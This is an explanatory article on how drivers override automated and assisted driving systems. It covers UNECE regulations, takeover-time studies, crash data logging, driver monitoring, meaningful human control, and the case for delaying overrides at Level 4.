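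During a transition demand, the driver can take back control more easily, just by taking hold of the wheel and being attentive, without pushing against the system. The system has just requested a driver, so a hand on the wheel is much more likely to be deliberate than it was a minute earlier. The driver can take over in the same way while the car is stopping itself because nobody responded. China's new mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4, GB 44721:2026, forbids a Level 3 car from blocking a takeover by its fallback user during such a stop, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The standard applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027.

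Regulation No. 157 lets the car resist its driver in one situation. If the system detects that the driver's input is creating an imminent risk of collision, it may reduce or suppress the effect of that input on any control. A collision is imminent if the car could not avoid it by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared, about half of what good tyres can manage on a dry road. At 100 km/h, a collision with a stationary obstacle becomes imminent at a distance of about 77 metres. If the driver avoiding the ladder is about to steer into a motorcycle alongside, the car may hold its lane.

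Each manufacturer may choose whether to use this permission, which depends on accurate sensor data about the motorcycle. The car may also delay switching off until its own emergency manoeuvre has removed the danger. After a severe failure of the vehicle or the system, the manufacturer may use other strategies for overrides and deactivation, but it must declare them and the technical service must assess them.

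### The rules for driver assistance

The rules for Level 2 assume that the driver is watching, and they mainly guard against a system that fails to respond to an override. Under UNECE Regulation No. 171, the driver must never need more than 50 newtons of force at the steering wheel to override the assistance. On a wheel 38 centimetres across, this force produces 9.5 newton metres of torque. Fifty newtons is about the force needed to lift a five-kilogram bag, which most adults can manage easily, though a driver with weak wrists might struggle.

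The older UN Regulation No. 79, on steering equipment, has the same 50-newton limit for lane-keeping assistance. Early drafts of its rules on automatic steering were vaguer, requiring designers to suppress "excessive intervention" so that the driver could still steer. In June 2016 the carmakers' association OICA proposed objective thresholds (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions*, 2016). An inspector can check a numerical limit with a force gauge, without having to argue about what "excessive" means.

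A maximum on the force needed to override steering assistance does not prevent accidental overrides. A manufacturer could comply by setting the threshold at 5 newtons, and the assistance would then give way whenever drivers shifted their grip. Regulation No. 157 requires protection against accidental overrides but sets no maximum force.

Regulation No. 171 also differs in what happens after an override, which UNECE defines there as a temporary intervention. The system may stay active as long as the driver's input has priority. Speed assistance resumes automatically after the driver accelerates, but if the driver brakes harder than the system, it stays off until the driver takes a separate action to restore it. The difference makes sense because people often accelerate briefly to pass a lorry, while someone who brakes may have seen a danger that the system missed, and a car that sped up again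 by itself would undo that decision.

### Override and deactivation

Deactivating the system makes the person in the seat the driver, whereas overriding it does not settle who is driving. Under Regulation No. 157, both can happen during a single press of the brake pedal. A driver who brakes with no hands on the wheel overrides the system, which stays active and keeps steering. If the driver then takes the wheel and pays attention, the system switches off.

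The introduction to UN R157 states that the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed provisions let the car suppress an input that would cause a collision. On 18 May 2026, the UK proposed changing "override" to "deactivate" in the introduction. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) gives no reason for the change and lists the proposal as under formal review.

The wording of the regulation suggests two possible reasons for the change. First, the regulation defines an override as happening while the system is still active, so the present sentence does not tell drivers what they would want to know, that they can always take back the driving. Using "deactivate" would make that clear. Second, it would remove the conflict with the rule on suppressed inputs. The sentence would still not be strictly true, because the car may delay deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre.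 The UK may also just have been making minor corrections, since the same proposal would delete an outdated reference to a 60 km/h speed limit. Changing the word would not affect how cars respond to their drivers, because the proposal does not change the provisions on driver input.

A driver who turns the system off may think some automation is still working. Both regulations therefore forbid the car from switching automatically to another mode that continuously steers or controls speed. A driver who leaves Level 3 goes back to driving manually, rather than to Level 2, which looks much the same but needs constant supervision. Emergency braking and stability control stay on. UNECE also lets a corrective steering function stay active for a while after automated lane keeping ends, gradually reducing its support as the driver gets used to steering again.

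UN Regulation No. 185, the new regulation for Levels 3 to 5, is less settled on how a driver takes back control because its drafting group still has to revisit deactivation. One provision concerns whether the user is looking at the area relevant to driving. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, that area is divided into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display, and a glance at one zone may be enough in some situations but not in others. Another concerns continuous information that enables a user to take over, which a manufacturer could supply with ambient lighting or a change in the dashboard's colour.

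Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft parallel global regulation, notes that the text sets no quantitative performance requirements. Manufacturers should therefore not expect it to specify an override force in newtons. The draft does require immediate feedback on whether an attempt to activate a feature has succeeded, which should keep drivers from letting go of the wheel when the car is not driving itself. A manufacturer will probably have to justify its override threshold in the safety case, much as it already must under Regulation No. 157.

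Under the new rules, an instruction given outside the car may also lead to deactivation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal that covers a police officer directing traffic in a way the system cannot follow. Handing control to the fallback user or deactivating the system to allow another solution would both be appropriate responses under the proposal. GlobalAutoRegs reports that an earlier version gives remote intervention and letting the officer drive as examples.

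### Sharing the wheel

Most of the overrides described so far are examples of traded control, in which authority over the steering or the speed switches from the system to the driver. Only one of them has authority at any moment. Traded control needs a threshold to trigger the switch.

In haptic shared control, the driver and the system both apply torque to the steering wheel at the same time, and the driver feels through the rim what the system is trying to do. ("Haptic" means related to touch.) A simple version behaves like a spring:

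system torque = stiffness × (planned wheel angle − actual wheel angle)

The torque from the driver's hands adds to the system's torque, and the wheel settles where the forces balance. Suppose the stiffness is 0.5 newton metres per degree and the driver holds the wheel 4 degrees away from the planned angle to pass to the left of a pothole. The system pulls back with 2 newton metres, or about 11 newtons at the rim of a 38-centimetre wheel. The driver can easily hold against that, and the wheel returns to the planned angle when the driver relaxes. At 19 degrees the pull would reach the 50-newton limit, so the designer has to cap the torque or reduce the stiffness.

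Shared control makes mistakes about the driver's intentions less serious. If the driver's knee brushes the wheel, the car moves slightly and the assistance stays on, and a driver who steers too gently still gets some response. But a stiff system can resist a driver who is reacting to something it hasn't detected, while a soft one gives little help. The driver may also lose track of how much of the steering is their own. Shared control only works while the driver is holding the wheel, so a fallback user who is reading cannot use it.

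Level 2 cars can combine the two kinds of control. Regulation No. 171 allows a system to let the driver make small steering corrections, such as to avoid a pothole, while a larger input overrides the assistance. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving* protocol includes "Driving Collaboration" in its assessment of driver engagement, alongside driver monitoring.

Hands-off driving would leave less room for the driver and the system to share control. A driver whose hands are off the wheel cannot feel through it what the system is doing, and has to reach for the rim before correcting the system. In January 2026 a UN working party adopted wider draft rules for Level 2 that cover hands-off use and manoeuvres the system starts by itself. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway's representative welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but warned that these extensions might bring driver assistance too close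 to automated driving. The European Transport Safety Council was also critical, calling the technology risky in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026).

### The record of who was driving

After a crash, the driver and the manufacturer may disagree about whether the driver had taken over from the automated driving system. Regulation No. 157 requires a data storage system that records when the automated driving system switched on and off and why. An event data recorder, by contrast, stores physical data about the crash, such as the car's speed.

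The log records whether the driver deactivated the system with the off switch or by steering, braking or accelerating. It also records transition demands and their causes, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions, severe failures, and every time the system reduced or suppressed the driver's input. Each entry has a date, a time accurate to within one second, and a link to the software version in use. The software version matters because an update could have changed the override threshold.

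Suppose the driver avoiding the ladder hits the crash barrier, and the log contains these entries:

- 14:03:17, start of emergency manoeuvre
- 14:03:18, driver input reduced
- 14:03:19, system off, steering override
- 14:03:20, event data recorder triggered

The log shows investigators that the system was already reacting and that it briefly resisted the driver, who might otherwise appear to have just steered into the barrier. They can ask the manufacturer what collision the system had detected and whether its resistance made the driver pull harder. If the system had still been on at impact, they would have asked why it failed to avoid the barrier, since UNECE requires an active system to avoid reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. Under national law, courts decide who pays or is convicted, but they can hardly do so without knowing whether the driver or the system was in control.

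The required entries leave gaps. At 100 km/h a car travels about 28 metres in a second, so a one-second error in a timestamp can matter a great deal, although the log must at least preserve the order of entries that share a timestamp. More seriously, "steering override" is the software's own classification. The regulation does not require the log to include the force on the wheel, how long it lasted or where the driver was looking, so an accidental push that passed the threshold would produce the same entry as a deliberate one. An entry showing that the driver took control one second before impact also does not show that the driver could have prevented it.

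Investigators also need access to the data, which must survive the impacts used in standard crash tests, remain retrievable if the car's main power supply fails, and be protected against tampering. Anyone with the right equipment can read it through the car's diagnostic port, subject to national law. That law may require dates and identifying details to be removed when investigators retrieve it together with the crash data. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. UNECE notes that regulators were considering a capacity of 2,500 timestamps to cover about six months of use, or about 14 a day.

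With Level 2 assistance, the driver remains responsible throughout, so the record is more useful for finding defects than for deciding who was driving. The definitions in UNECE Regulation No. 171 leave a small loophole, because they count a crash with injuries or a deployed airbag as a "safety-critical occurrence" only if the system was in "on" mode at the time of the collision. "On" includes standby, so a crash still counts if the driver only overrode the steering, but not if the driver switched the system off just before impact, even if the system caused the danger.

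Regulation No. 185 also requires a data storage system, according to UN News. This system could record more than the lane-keeping rules require. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a May 2026 proposal for the parallel global regulation specified images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. Images of the road could show investigators whether there was a motorcycle beside the car.

Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would require data on the system's activation and deactivation to be available on the vehicle's display, so that a driver or police officer could check it at the roadside without the manufacturer's help. However, data protection rules may restrict access to the timestamps. Without them, the driver could see that the system had switched off but not whether it did so before or after a crash.

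## Whether an override gives a person real control

An override gives a driver authority over the car, but the driver also needs time to notice a problem, reach the controls and work out what to do. With Level 2 driver assistance, that time starts when something goes wrong, often without warning. With a Level 3 system, it usually starts when the car asks the driver to take over (a "transition demand"), and UN rules set out what the car must do next.

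### From the transition demand to a standstill

Suppose a fallback user is reading the news on the dashboard screen while an automated lane keeping system drives at 130 km/h, the highest speed that UN Regulation No. 157 allows. The system reaches its limits and issues a transition demand. UNECE's rules require the news to disappear from the screen at once. The car shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel and adds a sound, a vibration or both. Meanwhile the system keeps driving, and it is allowed to slow down but not to stop unless the traffic requires it.

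Within four seconds, the warning must become more insistent and include something the driver can feel. If the driver still does nothing, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre at least ten seconds after the demand started. It turns on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The table shows how far a car travels if it holds its speed until the earliest permitted start of the manoeuvre.

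| Speed | Distance after 4 seconds | Distance after 10 seconds | Distance and time to standstill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 67 m | 167 m | 201 m, 14 seconds |
| 100 km/h | 111 m | 278 m | 374 m, 17 seconds |
| 130 km/h | 144 m | 361 m | 524 m, 19 seconds |

The car waits ten seconds for the driver to take over, but the road ahead may not stay clear for that long. If the system knows in advance that it will have to stop driving, for example at a motorway exit, it must issue the takeover demand early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. For roadworks or missing lane markings, it issues the demand when it detects them, which can be late. At 130 km/h, UNECE requires the sensors to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in about four seconds. Braking from that speed at 5 metres per second squared takes 130 metres. If a broken-down lorry comes into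 view at 150 metres, the system has about half a second to start braking, which is too short for a driver who is reading the news to help. The regulation therefore requires the system to deal with hazards for as long as it is active, including while it waits for the driver.

If a severe failure occurs, such as a loss of power or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, the manoeuvre may begin immediately, and UNECE accepts that the system may no longer meet all its requirements. The system must still aim to hand over control safely, but the driver may have the least time to help when that help would be most valuable.

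### How long drivers take

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the start of the request until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

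Much of that range reflects what the experimenters asked people to do. Participants who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. Takeover time depends on motivation as well as ability, so drivers who were slow in a relaxed experiment may have been able to respond faster.

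Comparisons within the same experiment are more informative. Zhang and colleagues found that holding a phone or tablet added an average of 1.33 seconds to the time drivers needed to take over, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over. A request with a sound or vibration saved about 1.4 seconds compared with one that appeared only on a screen, though few studies tested this. Age had no consistent effect.

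Average takeover times hide the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Eriksson and Stanton tested 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a simulated car at 70 miles per hour, with and without a distracting task and with nothing urgent happening on the road (University of Southampton, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017). The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite this spread as a reason to report whole distributions instead of averages.

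Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail to the right, with a mean of 3 seconds and a median of 2.5. About 4 drivers in 100 would then need more than 7 seconds, and 1 in 100 would need more than 10. If a carmaker's customers received 10,000 transition demands a day, about 100 would still be unanswered after 10 seconds, when the car was ready to stop itself.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles to find how much time a car should give a driver to take over. Researchers have often used 7 seconds, but some concluded it was too short for many drivers. In a sample of studies that Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended time ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. On average it exceeded the driver's takeover time by 6 seconds, more than twice the takeover time itself. Drivers evidently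 need most of the recommended time after they first touch the controls.

Liang and colleagues found, however, that giving drivers more time improves results only up to a point and then worsens them, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat an early request as a false alarm. They suggest that the car should predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. A driver with a phone in one hand might get a predicted 4 seconds plus a 6-second buffer, and a driver already watching the road 2 seconds plus a 4-second buffer. This is promising for planned handovers, but it cannot give drivers more warning when the sensors have only just detected the problem.

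Researchers disagree about what slows drivers' takeovers. Zhang and colleagues associated urgent situations with faster takeovers and the presence of other traffic with slower ones. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, reports the opposite for both. Liang and colleagues attribute many such conflicts to differences in experimental design. The newer synthesis also links shorter takeover times to harsher braking and steering, more drifting within the lane and moderately more crashes. Taking over quickly may not have caused the crashes, since a driver with little time has to react both quickly and sharply. Even so, a carmaker needs more than short takeover times to show that handovers are safe.

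Nearly all the experiments in Zhang and colleagues' collection took place in simulators, and only five used a real car. *Driver Response to Take-Over Requests in Real Traffic* (2023) reports an experiment on actual roads in which every participant switched off the automation within ten seconds of the request. This supports the ten-second wait in the UN rules, at least for drivers who are awake and know they are in a study. For 72% of requests, drivers first looked at the instrument display rather than at the road, before they had their hands on the wheel and a foot on the pedal and switched the automation off.

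### Holding the wheel and understanding the road

Experts call a driver's grasp of what is happening "situation awareness" and divide it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. A driver might see a motorcycle in the mirror, realise it is gaining on the car and expect it to be alongside in three seconds. The driver needs all three to decide whether to change lanes, but can grab the wheel without any of them.

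*Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, from UDV, the German insurers' accident research body, describes a simulator experiment that compared how long drivers took to switch off the system with how long they took to understand the situation. The 60 participants were between 20 and 76 years old. After a highly distracting drive, 90% of them had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals within 6 to 7, and had switched off the system within 7 to 8. But they took 12 to 15 seconds to also glance at the mirror and the speedometer, which UDV treats as signs that they understood the situation. Some of these reactions came up to 5 seconds later than those of people who had been driving manually.

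Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) summarised earlier research as showing that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a report on the British government's website, gives a range of 3 to 20 seconds. A mirror glance is only a rough indicator of awareness, since a driver can look without taking anything in, or may already have noticed the motorcycle directly. Still, UDV's results and the upper end of the British report's range suggest that some drivers will need more than ten seconds.

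During a transition demand, a driver can switch the system off just by holding the wheel and looking at the road ahead. If UDV's times carry over to a real motorway, a driver could meet both conditions after 7 seconds but not check a mirror until 12 to 15 seconds after the demand. At 130 km/h, the car would travel between 180 and 290 metres in the meantime, with the system off and a driver who didn't know what was behind. If the driver had ignored the demand, the system would still be driving. Stopping on a motorway has its own dangers, but it is uncomfortable that a driver who responds promptly can take over knowing less about the surrounding traffic than the system had detected.

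Drivers using Level 2 assistance often take over without any request. Wang and Zhou studied these takeovers on real roads, using 16,446 video clips from 364 drivers and data on the cars' speed, steering and braking. Their main analysis covered 6,206 takeovers in which the car was staying in its lane or following another vehicle, and excluded turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights. When the driver braked or steered, the first movement came before the assistance switched off in 65.6% of cases, though typically by less than a tenth of a second.

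In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at the takeover. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 3 seconds. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the takeover.

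These results sound worse than they are, because time to collision can keep falling even when a driver is braking hard enough. If the gap is *s*, the closing speed is *c* and the driver brakes harder than the car in front by *b*, time to collision starts to rise only when *b* is greater than *c*²/*s*, which is 3.3 metres per second squared in the example. But steady braking at just over half that rate would prevent the collision, so a driver braking at 2 metres per second squared would be avoiding it even while time to collision was still falling.

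The clips show that taking over and being in control are separate events. Wang and Zhou estimate that the danger took a median of 2.1 seconds to resolve after the driver took over, and that about a quarter of cases were still unresolved after five seconds. In a separate review of 749 safety-critical takeovers, they classed 323 as rapid approaches to a vehicle ahead. The time to collision fell below 2 seconds in 40% of those. The data can't show how many of the drivers prevented a crash, because nobody knows what the assistance would have done if they had left it on.

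### What driver monitoring can establish

A car can check some of the conditions for a good takeover in advance. Regulation No. 157 distinguishes between a driver who is available and one who is attentive. An available driver may be reading but is awake, in the seat and able to respond. UNECE requires at least two separate signs of availability within the past 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or pressing one of the driver's controls. If the signs are missing, the car warns the driver, and if the warning goes on for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. Leaving the seat for more than a second triggers a demand directly.

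If a carmaker used all of this time, a driver who fell asleep would get a warning after 30 seconds and a transition demand 15 seconds later, and the car would begin to stop at least 10 seconds after that. At 130 km/h, the car would travel almost two kilometres in those 55 seconds. This may be tolerable at Level 3 because the system is still driving. At Level 2, nobody would be watching the road, so monitoring has to check that the driver is paying attention and react much sooner.

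Each sensor measures something narrow. A steering-wheel sensor can detect a hand, so the driver can probably steer quickly, but the driver may be looking at a phone in the other hand. A camera can detect that the driver's eyes are pointed at the road, if sunglasses or poor light do not interfere and it works equally well for different faces. However, it cannot detect whether the driver has noticed the brake lights ahead. Liang and colleagues describe sensors for a driver's mental state, such as heart-rate trackers, as still emerging and easily disturbed by movement.

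ETSC made this the centre of its objection to the wider Level 2 rules that a UN working party endorsed in January 2026. The rules would let a car on a motorway start overtaking by itself while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The main safeguard is that the driver must stay "visually engaged", which the car checks by monitoring whether the driver is looking ahead. ETSC argues that a driver can watch the road without being mentally ready to step in. It also expects attention to decline as the assistance improves, because people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely makes mistakes. Its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, points out that the driver remains fully responsible in law and might have to step in within a split second.

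Regulators had considered part of this problem before ETSC made its statement. The UN text published on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library, warns that as a system improves, drivers are likely to trust it more and may supervise it less closely, or even mistake it for full automation. The regulators' answer is to keep the driver involved and monitor that involvement, but their reasoning doesn't address the difference between looking and thinking.

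The regulators' approach is defensible because a check that doesn't prove readiness can still be useful if it catches a large share of unready drivers. In the real-traffic experiment, where drivers were looking when the request came was more strongly associated with how the takeover went than their practice with earlier requests was. Drivers looking at their phones are surely worse supervisors than drivers looking ahead, and a camera can detect where they are looking.

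But the same UN text relies heavily on the driver. It states that a Level 2 system may be unable to follow every country's traffic rules during some manoeuvres, and that the driver's continued involvement compensates for this. If the car can verify only where the driver is looking, that involvement is partly an assumption. ETSC is right about this, though its statement gives no figures for how often drivers who look attentive fail to react. ETSC also complains that Europe has no central agency to collect and investigate crashes involving assisted driving, as NHTSA does in the United States. Without such records, neither ETSC nor the regulators can say how large the remaining risk is.

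### Meaningful human control

Diplomats considered whether people had real control over weapons before the same question arose about drivers and overrides. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons by Article 36, a campaign group. Critics doubted that soldiers were in control if they could veto a computer's recommendation to press a button but always followed it. The phrase soon became central to UN talks on autonomous weapons and later spread to cars and medicine.

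Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology gave the idea a philosophical basis in 2018. They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's argument that people are morally responsible for an action when the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone who would have stopped on seeing a child in the road meets the first requirement, while someone acting under hypnosis fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted these requirements into two conditions for machines.

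The tracking condition is that the system's behaviour must respond to the reasons of the relevant people, who need not be in the car. If a council lowers the speed limit outside a school to protect children, a car that slows down there is tracking the council's reasons, even while its passenger is asleep. If a driver nudges the wheel to avoid a pothole and the car responds, it is tracking the driver's immediate reasons. The tracing condition is that responsibility for what the system does must be traceable to at least one human being.

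On this account, a well-designed robotaxi could meet both conditions for control with nobody in the driver's seat, while a car with an excellent override could fail them even with someone holding the wheel. The idea is useful here because it lets designers ask who has control without assuming that it must be the person in the seat.

To make the conditions easier for engineers to act on, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four properties from them. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, summarise them as follows:

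- The developers define the system's "moral operational design domain", which covers the social and moral conditions in which it may act as well as the roads and weather, and build in ways of keeping it there.
- The people and the system have compatible pictures of each other, their surroundings and that domain.
- People have both the ability and the authority to control the outcome.
- Every action of the system has a link to at least one person who is aware of being responsible.

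Other Delft work divides these duties among the government, the approval authority, the manufacturer and the driver. Each has some control, and the aim is to define what each must do and what skills they need to do it. If the car leaves its domain, control should pass to someone who is able to take it.

### Authority without ability

In the earlier example, the driver was reading at 130 km/h. After 7 seconds the driver takes the wheel and looks ahead, and the system switches off. Two seconds later the driver swerves round a slow lorry into a motorcycle that was coming up from behind. The driver did use the override. The table compares what Regulation No. 157 gave the driver with the four properties.

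| Property | What the regulation provides | What the driver was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Defined domain | The system recognises its limits and asks for help | Little, if it asked early enough |
| Compatible pictures | An image of hands on a wheel, with explanatory text optional | The reason for the request, and the motorcycle |
| Ability and authority | A working override and, in most cases, at least ten seconds | Enough time to understand the traffic |
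| Link to a responsible person | A log of who was driving | A fair basis for blame |

The third property fails because it requires both the authority to steer and the ability to steer well. The car gave the driver the authority, but the driver momentarily lacked the ability. Telling the driver about the motorcycle might have helped, as might keeping the system active until the driver had looked in the mirror, but a more forceful override or a bigger button would not have.

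The fourth property looks satisfied, because the driver is identified in the log. George and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people tend to blame drivers of partly automated cars even for crashes those drivers could not have prevented. They argue that responsibility should be proportional to a person's real influence, and so should shrink as automation takes over more of the task. In practice, a Level 2 driver does less but remains just as responsible, while manufacturers often use disclaimers to distance themselves from the outcome.

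A driver who chose to switch on a Level 2 system, knew the conditions, and then watched a film can fairly be blamed, because they could have paid attention. That choice is a weaker reason to blame a driver who was watching the road and had one second to correct an unexpected swerve, since agreeing to supervise the car doesn't make a person react faster. If the time was too short for nearly any driver, the responsibility belongs with whoever chose how much time to give, usually the manufacturer and the authority that approved the design.

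An investigator could apply this test by asking how many ordinary drivers would have avoided the crash with the same warning. The driver bears some responsibility if 95 in 100 would have, but if only 5 would have, the override mainly served to identify someone to blame. To decide the harder cases in between, courts would need much better evidence on takeover times in real traffic than anyone has yet collected.

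### An experiment on felt control

George and colleagues studied whether researchers could measure meaningful human control while people drive. They recruited 24 people aged 23 to 36, mostly through contacts at their university in Delft. Each participant wore a virtual-reality headset and sat at a steering wheel that could push back. The simulated car drove along a rural two-way road at a fixed 50 km/h, and participants could steer but had no pedals. They repeatedly had to overtake slower traffic while other vehicles were coming towards them.

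After one manual run, each participant drove eight runs with automated steering. In each of the eight, the automation failed silently once, following a path that would hit a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened. The experimenters had warned participants that the automation was unreliable and that they must intervene when it behaved unsafely.

Four of the eight runs used haptic shared control, in which the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel. The other four used traded control, in which the automation stopped steering completely when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque. It began to resume steering once the driver's torque had stayed below that level for more than a second. On a wheel 38 centimetres across, 0.2 newton metres is about 1 newton at the rim, which is the weight of a small apple and a tiny fraction of the effort that UN rules permit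 for Level 2. Drivers could therefore take control with very little effort, but if they relaxed too soon, the faulty automation would start steering again.

Shared control did better on several measures. Under traded control, drivers took longer to react to the failure, by 1.33 standard deviations, a large difference. They also used more peak force and came somewhat closer to hitting the motorcyclist. Drivers intervened more often under shared control. There was no clear difference in how smoothly the car moved or how much the driver and the automation pushed against each other.

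Some of this advantage may come from how George and colleagues measured it. Under shared control, a reaction began when the driver's force first opposed the automation's, whereas under traded control it began when the automation lost authority. They also counted interventions differently. They measured closeness to the motorcyclist the same way in both modes, so those results are easier to compare, and the difference was smaller, at about a third of a standard deviation.

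After each run, participants rated their experience from 1 to 10. Under shared control, they reported feeling safer and more in control, trusting the car more, understanding it better and having a stronger sense of working with it. George and colleagues had not predicted these differences and treat them as exploratory. In written answers, participants liked being able to steer at any time and disliked forces that pushed against their intentions. Some found the forces in traded control more invasive and had trouble readjusting after abrupt takeovers.

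Participants felt highly responsible in both modes, with no significant difference. Being told they were responsible seems to have been enough for most of them to accept it, even though the automation's faults may have limited what they could do. This is troubling if we hope drivers will object when designers ask too much of them. A few participants felt less responsible at times, either because the wheel had forced them into a move or because they had stopped steering and the car seemed able to manage alone.

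The study confirmed only one of 15 predicted links between driving data and ratings. The more the driver and automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. The car followed a recorded path and did not adapt, so it did not understand any of the drivers. A carmaker could therefore produce the feeling of being understood simply by making the steering gentler. Another link was significant but opposite to the prediction, as drivers who reacted later to the failure tended to feel more in control. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in charge.

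The experiment's sample was small, young and academic, nobody was in real danger, and the two control modes were simple versions without the warnings a production car would have. The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence for its method, not as general findings about drivers. It also stresses that feeling in control does not prove that a driver is in control. The experiment makes a modest case for keeping drivers physically involved in steering at Level 2, but it provides no evidence about a Level 3 driver who is reading.

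### Could an inspector certify it?

Liu and Xu report that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition and that its vagueness makes it hard to use directly in policy or law. They describe it as more of a philosophy of control than a specific theory that people can act on. An approval authority must approve or reject a particular car, and two inspectors who both accept the concept could easily reach different decisions.

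George and colleagues think experiments like theirs could help. A manufacturer would pick a scenario in which the driver and the automation might conflict, choose the properties that matter in it, and measure how people behave and how they feel. The manufacturer could include the results in the safety case it submits for approval. If the results were poor, the authority could ask for changes to the design or require more training.

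Such a procedure should rely on drivers' behaviour and give their ratings little weight. A driver who reacted late but felt more in control would raise the score, and a manufacturer could raise it with softer steering. To test the third property, for example, an authority might require that 95 of 100 drivers of different ages, interrupted while reading at 130 km/h, can identify the nearest hazard and choose a safe lane within ten seconds of the transition demand. These numbers are invented, but an inspector could test a car against them, and a car that passed would give most drivers enough time to understand the traffic around them as well as a working override.

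Inspectors can also check parts of the other properties. They can test whether the system detects the limits of its domain, ask drivers whether they understood why the car prompted them to take over, and confirm that the log records who was driving. UN rules already require some of this without using the phrase. The objection therefore applies to the concept as a whole, but not to its parts if somebody sets the thresholds.

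Tracking is harder to break down. It requires the car to respond to the reasons of the relevant people, who may disagree, as a passenger in a hurry and a cyclist ahead often do. No test can settle whose reasons should count for more, so legislators would have to decide that before an inspector could check the car's compliance. Tracing, by contrast, is too easy to satisfy. Taken literally, it requires a link to only one person, which a manufacturer could provide by naming the driver in the manual. An authority that certified the link without testing the driver's ability would officially approve the mismatch that the concept was supposed to prevent.

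## When an override should be limited, delayed or left out

A driver who takes the wheel without understanding the traffic can cause a crash that the car would have avoided. Designers could delay the override, restrict who may use it or leave it out. Each option takes control away from the person in the car, and the reasons for doing so depend on what the car can handle alone and who else is at risk.

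### The AI4People rule

In the AI4People guidelines, Lütge and colleagues make the override depend on the level of automation:

- Up to and including Level 3, the driver should be able to override the system at any time.
- At Level 4, there should be an override that works only when it does not affect or undermine the vehicle's safety mechanisms. A time lag might help to achieve this.
- At Level 5, no override is necessary.

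They add that if the driver's abilities are impaired, for instance by alcohol, the car should limit the override and ask for confirmation first.

Overrides are restricted at Level 4 because the car plans several moves ahead, and someone who interrupts the plan halfway may increase the risk for everyone nearby. Lütge and colleagues argue that an override at Level 5 could exclude people who cannot drive, put people who are out of practice in charge, suggest that the system might fail, and limit new and more comfortable designs. They also argue that more overriding does not always mean more autonomy, because autonomy requires informed and deliberate control, which a passenger who grabs the wheel in fright does not have.

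UN Regulation No. 157 already limits overrides at Level 3 by letting a car suppress driver input that would cause an imminent collision.

### Three cases

Suppose a private Level 4 car with a steering wheel and pedals is overtaking a tractor on a country road at 80 km/h. It has enough room to finish before the next oncoming car, but the passenger panics and brakes while level with the tractor. Obeying would slow the car in the wrong lane, whereas waiting three seconds would let it finish overtaking, return to its own lane and then hand over control. The AI4People rule gives the right answer here, though it leaves "safety mechanisms" undefined. A car is nearly always in the middle of some plan, and a manufacturer could use that as a reason to postpone every override. A regulator would have to set a maximum delay, and should probably also require the car to acknowledge the request at once.

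Now suppose the same car is alone in its lane and the passenger brakes because a fallen cable, which the sensors have missed, is hanging across the road. At 80 km/h the car travels 67 metres in three seconds, so the delay that prevented a crash beside the tractor could now cause one. The car cannot tell sensible braking from panic by checking whether the braking is necessary, because it has not detected the cable.

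Designers could partly resolve this conflict by having the car obey the brake at once when it is in its own lane with nothing close behind, but delay steering and acceleration commands until it has finished its manoeuvre. Braking needlessly on an empty road delays the trip by only a few seconds, which is acceptable because the person may occasionally be braking for a real hazard the car has missed, such as a cable. The conflict remains when a lorry is following closely, because a needless stop could then injure someone.

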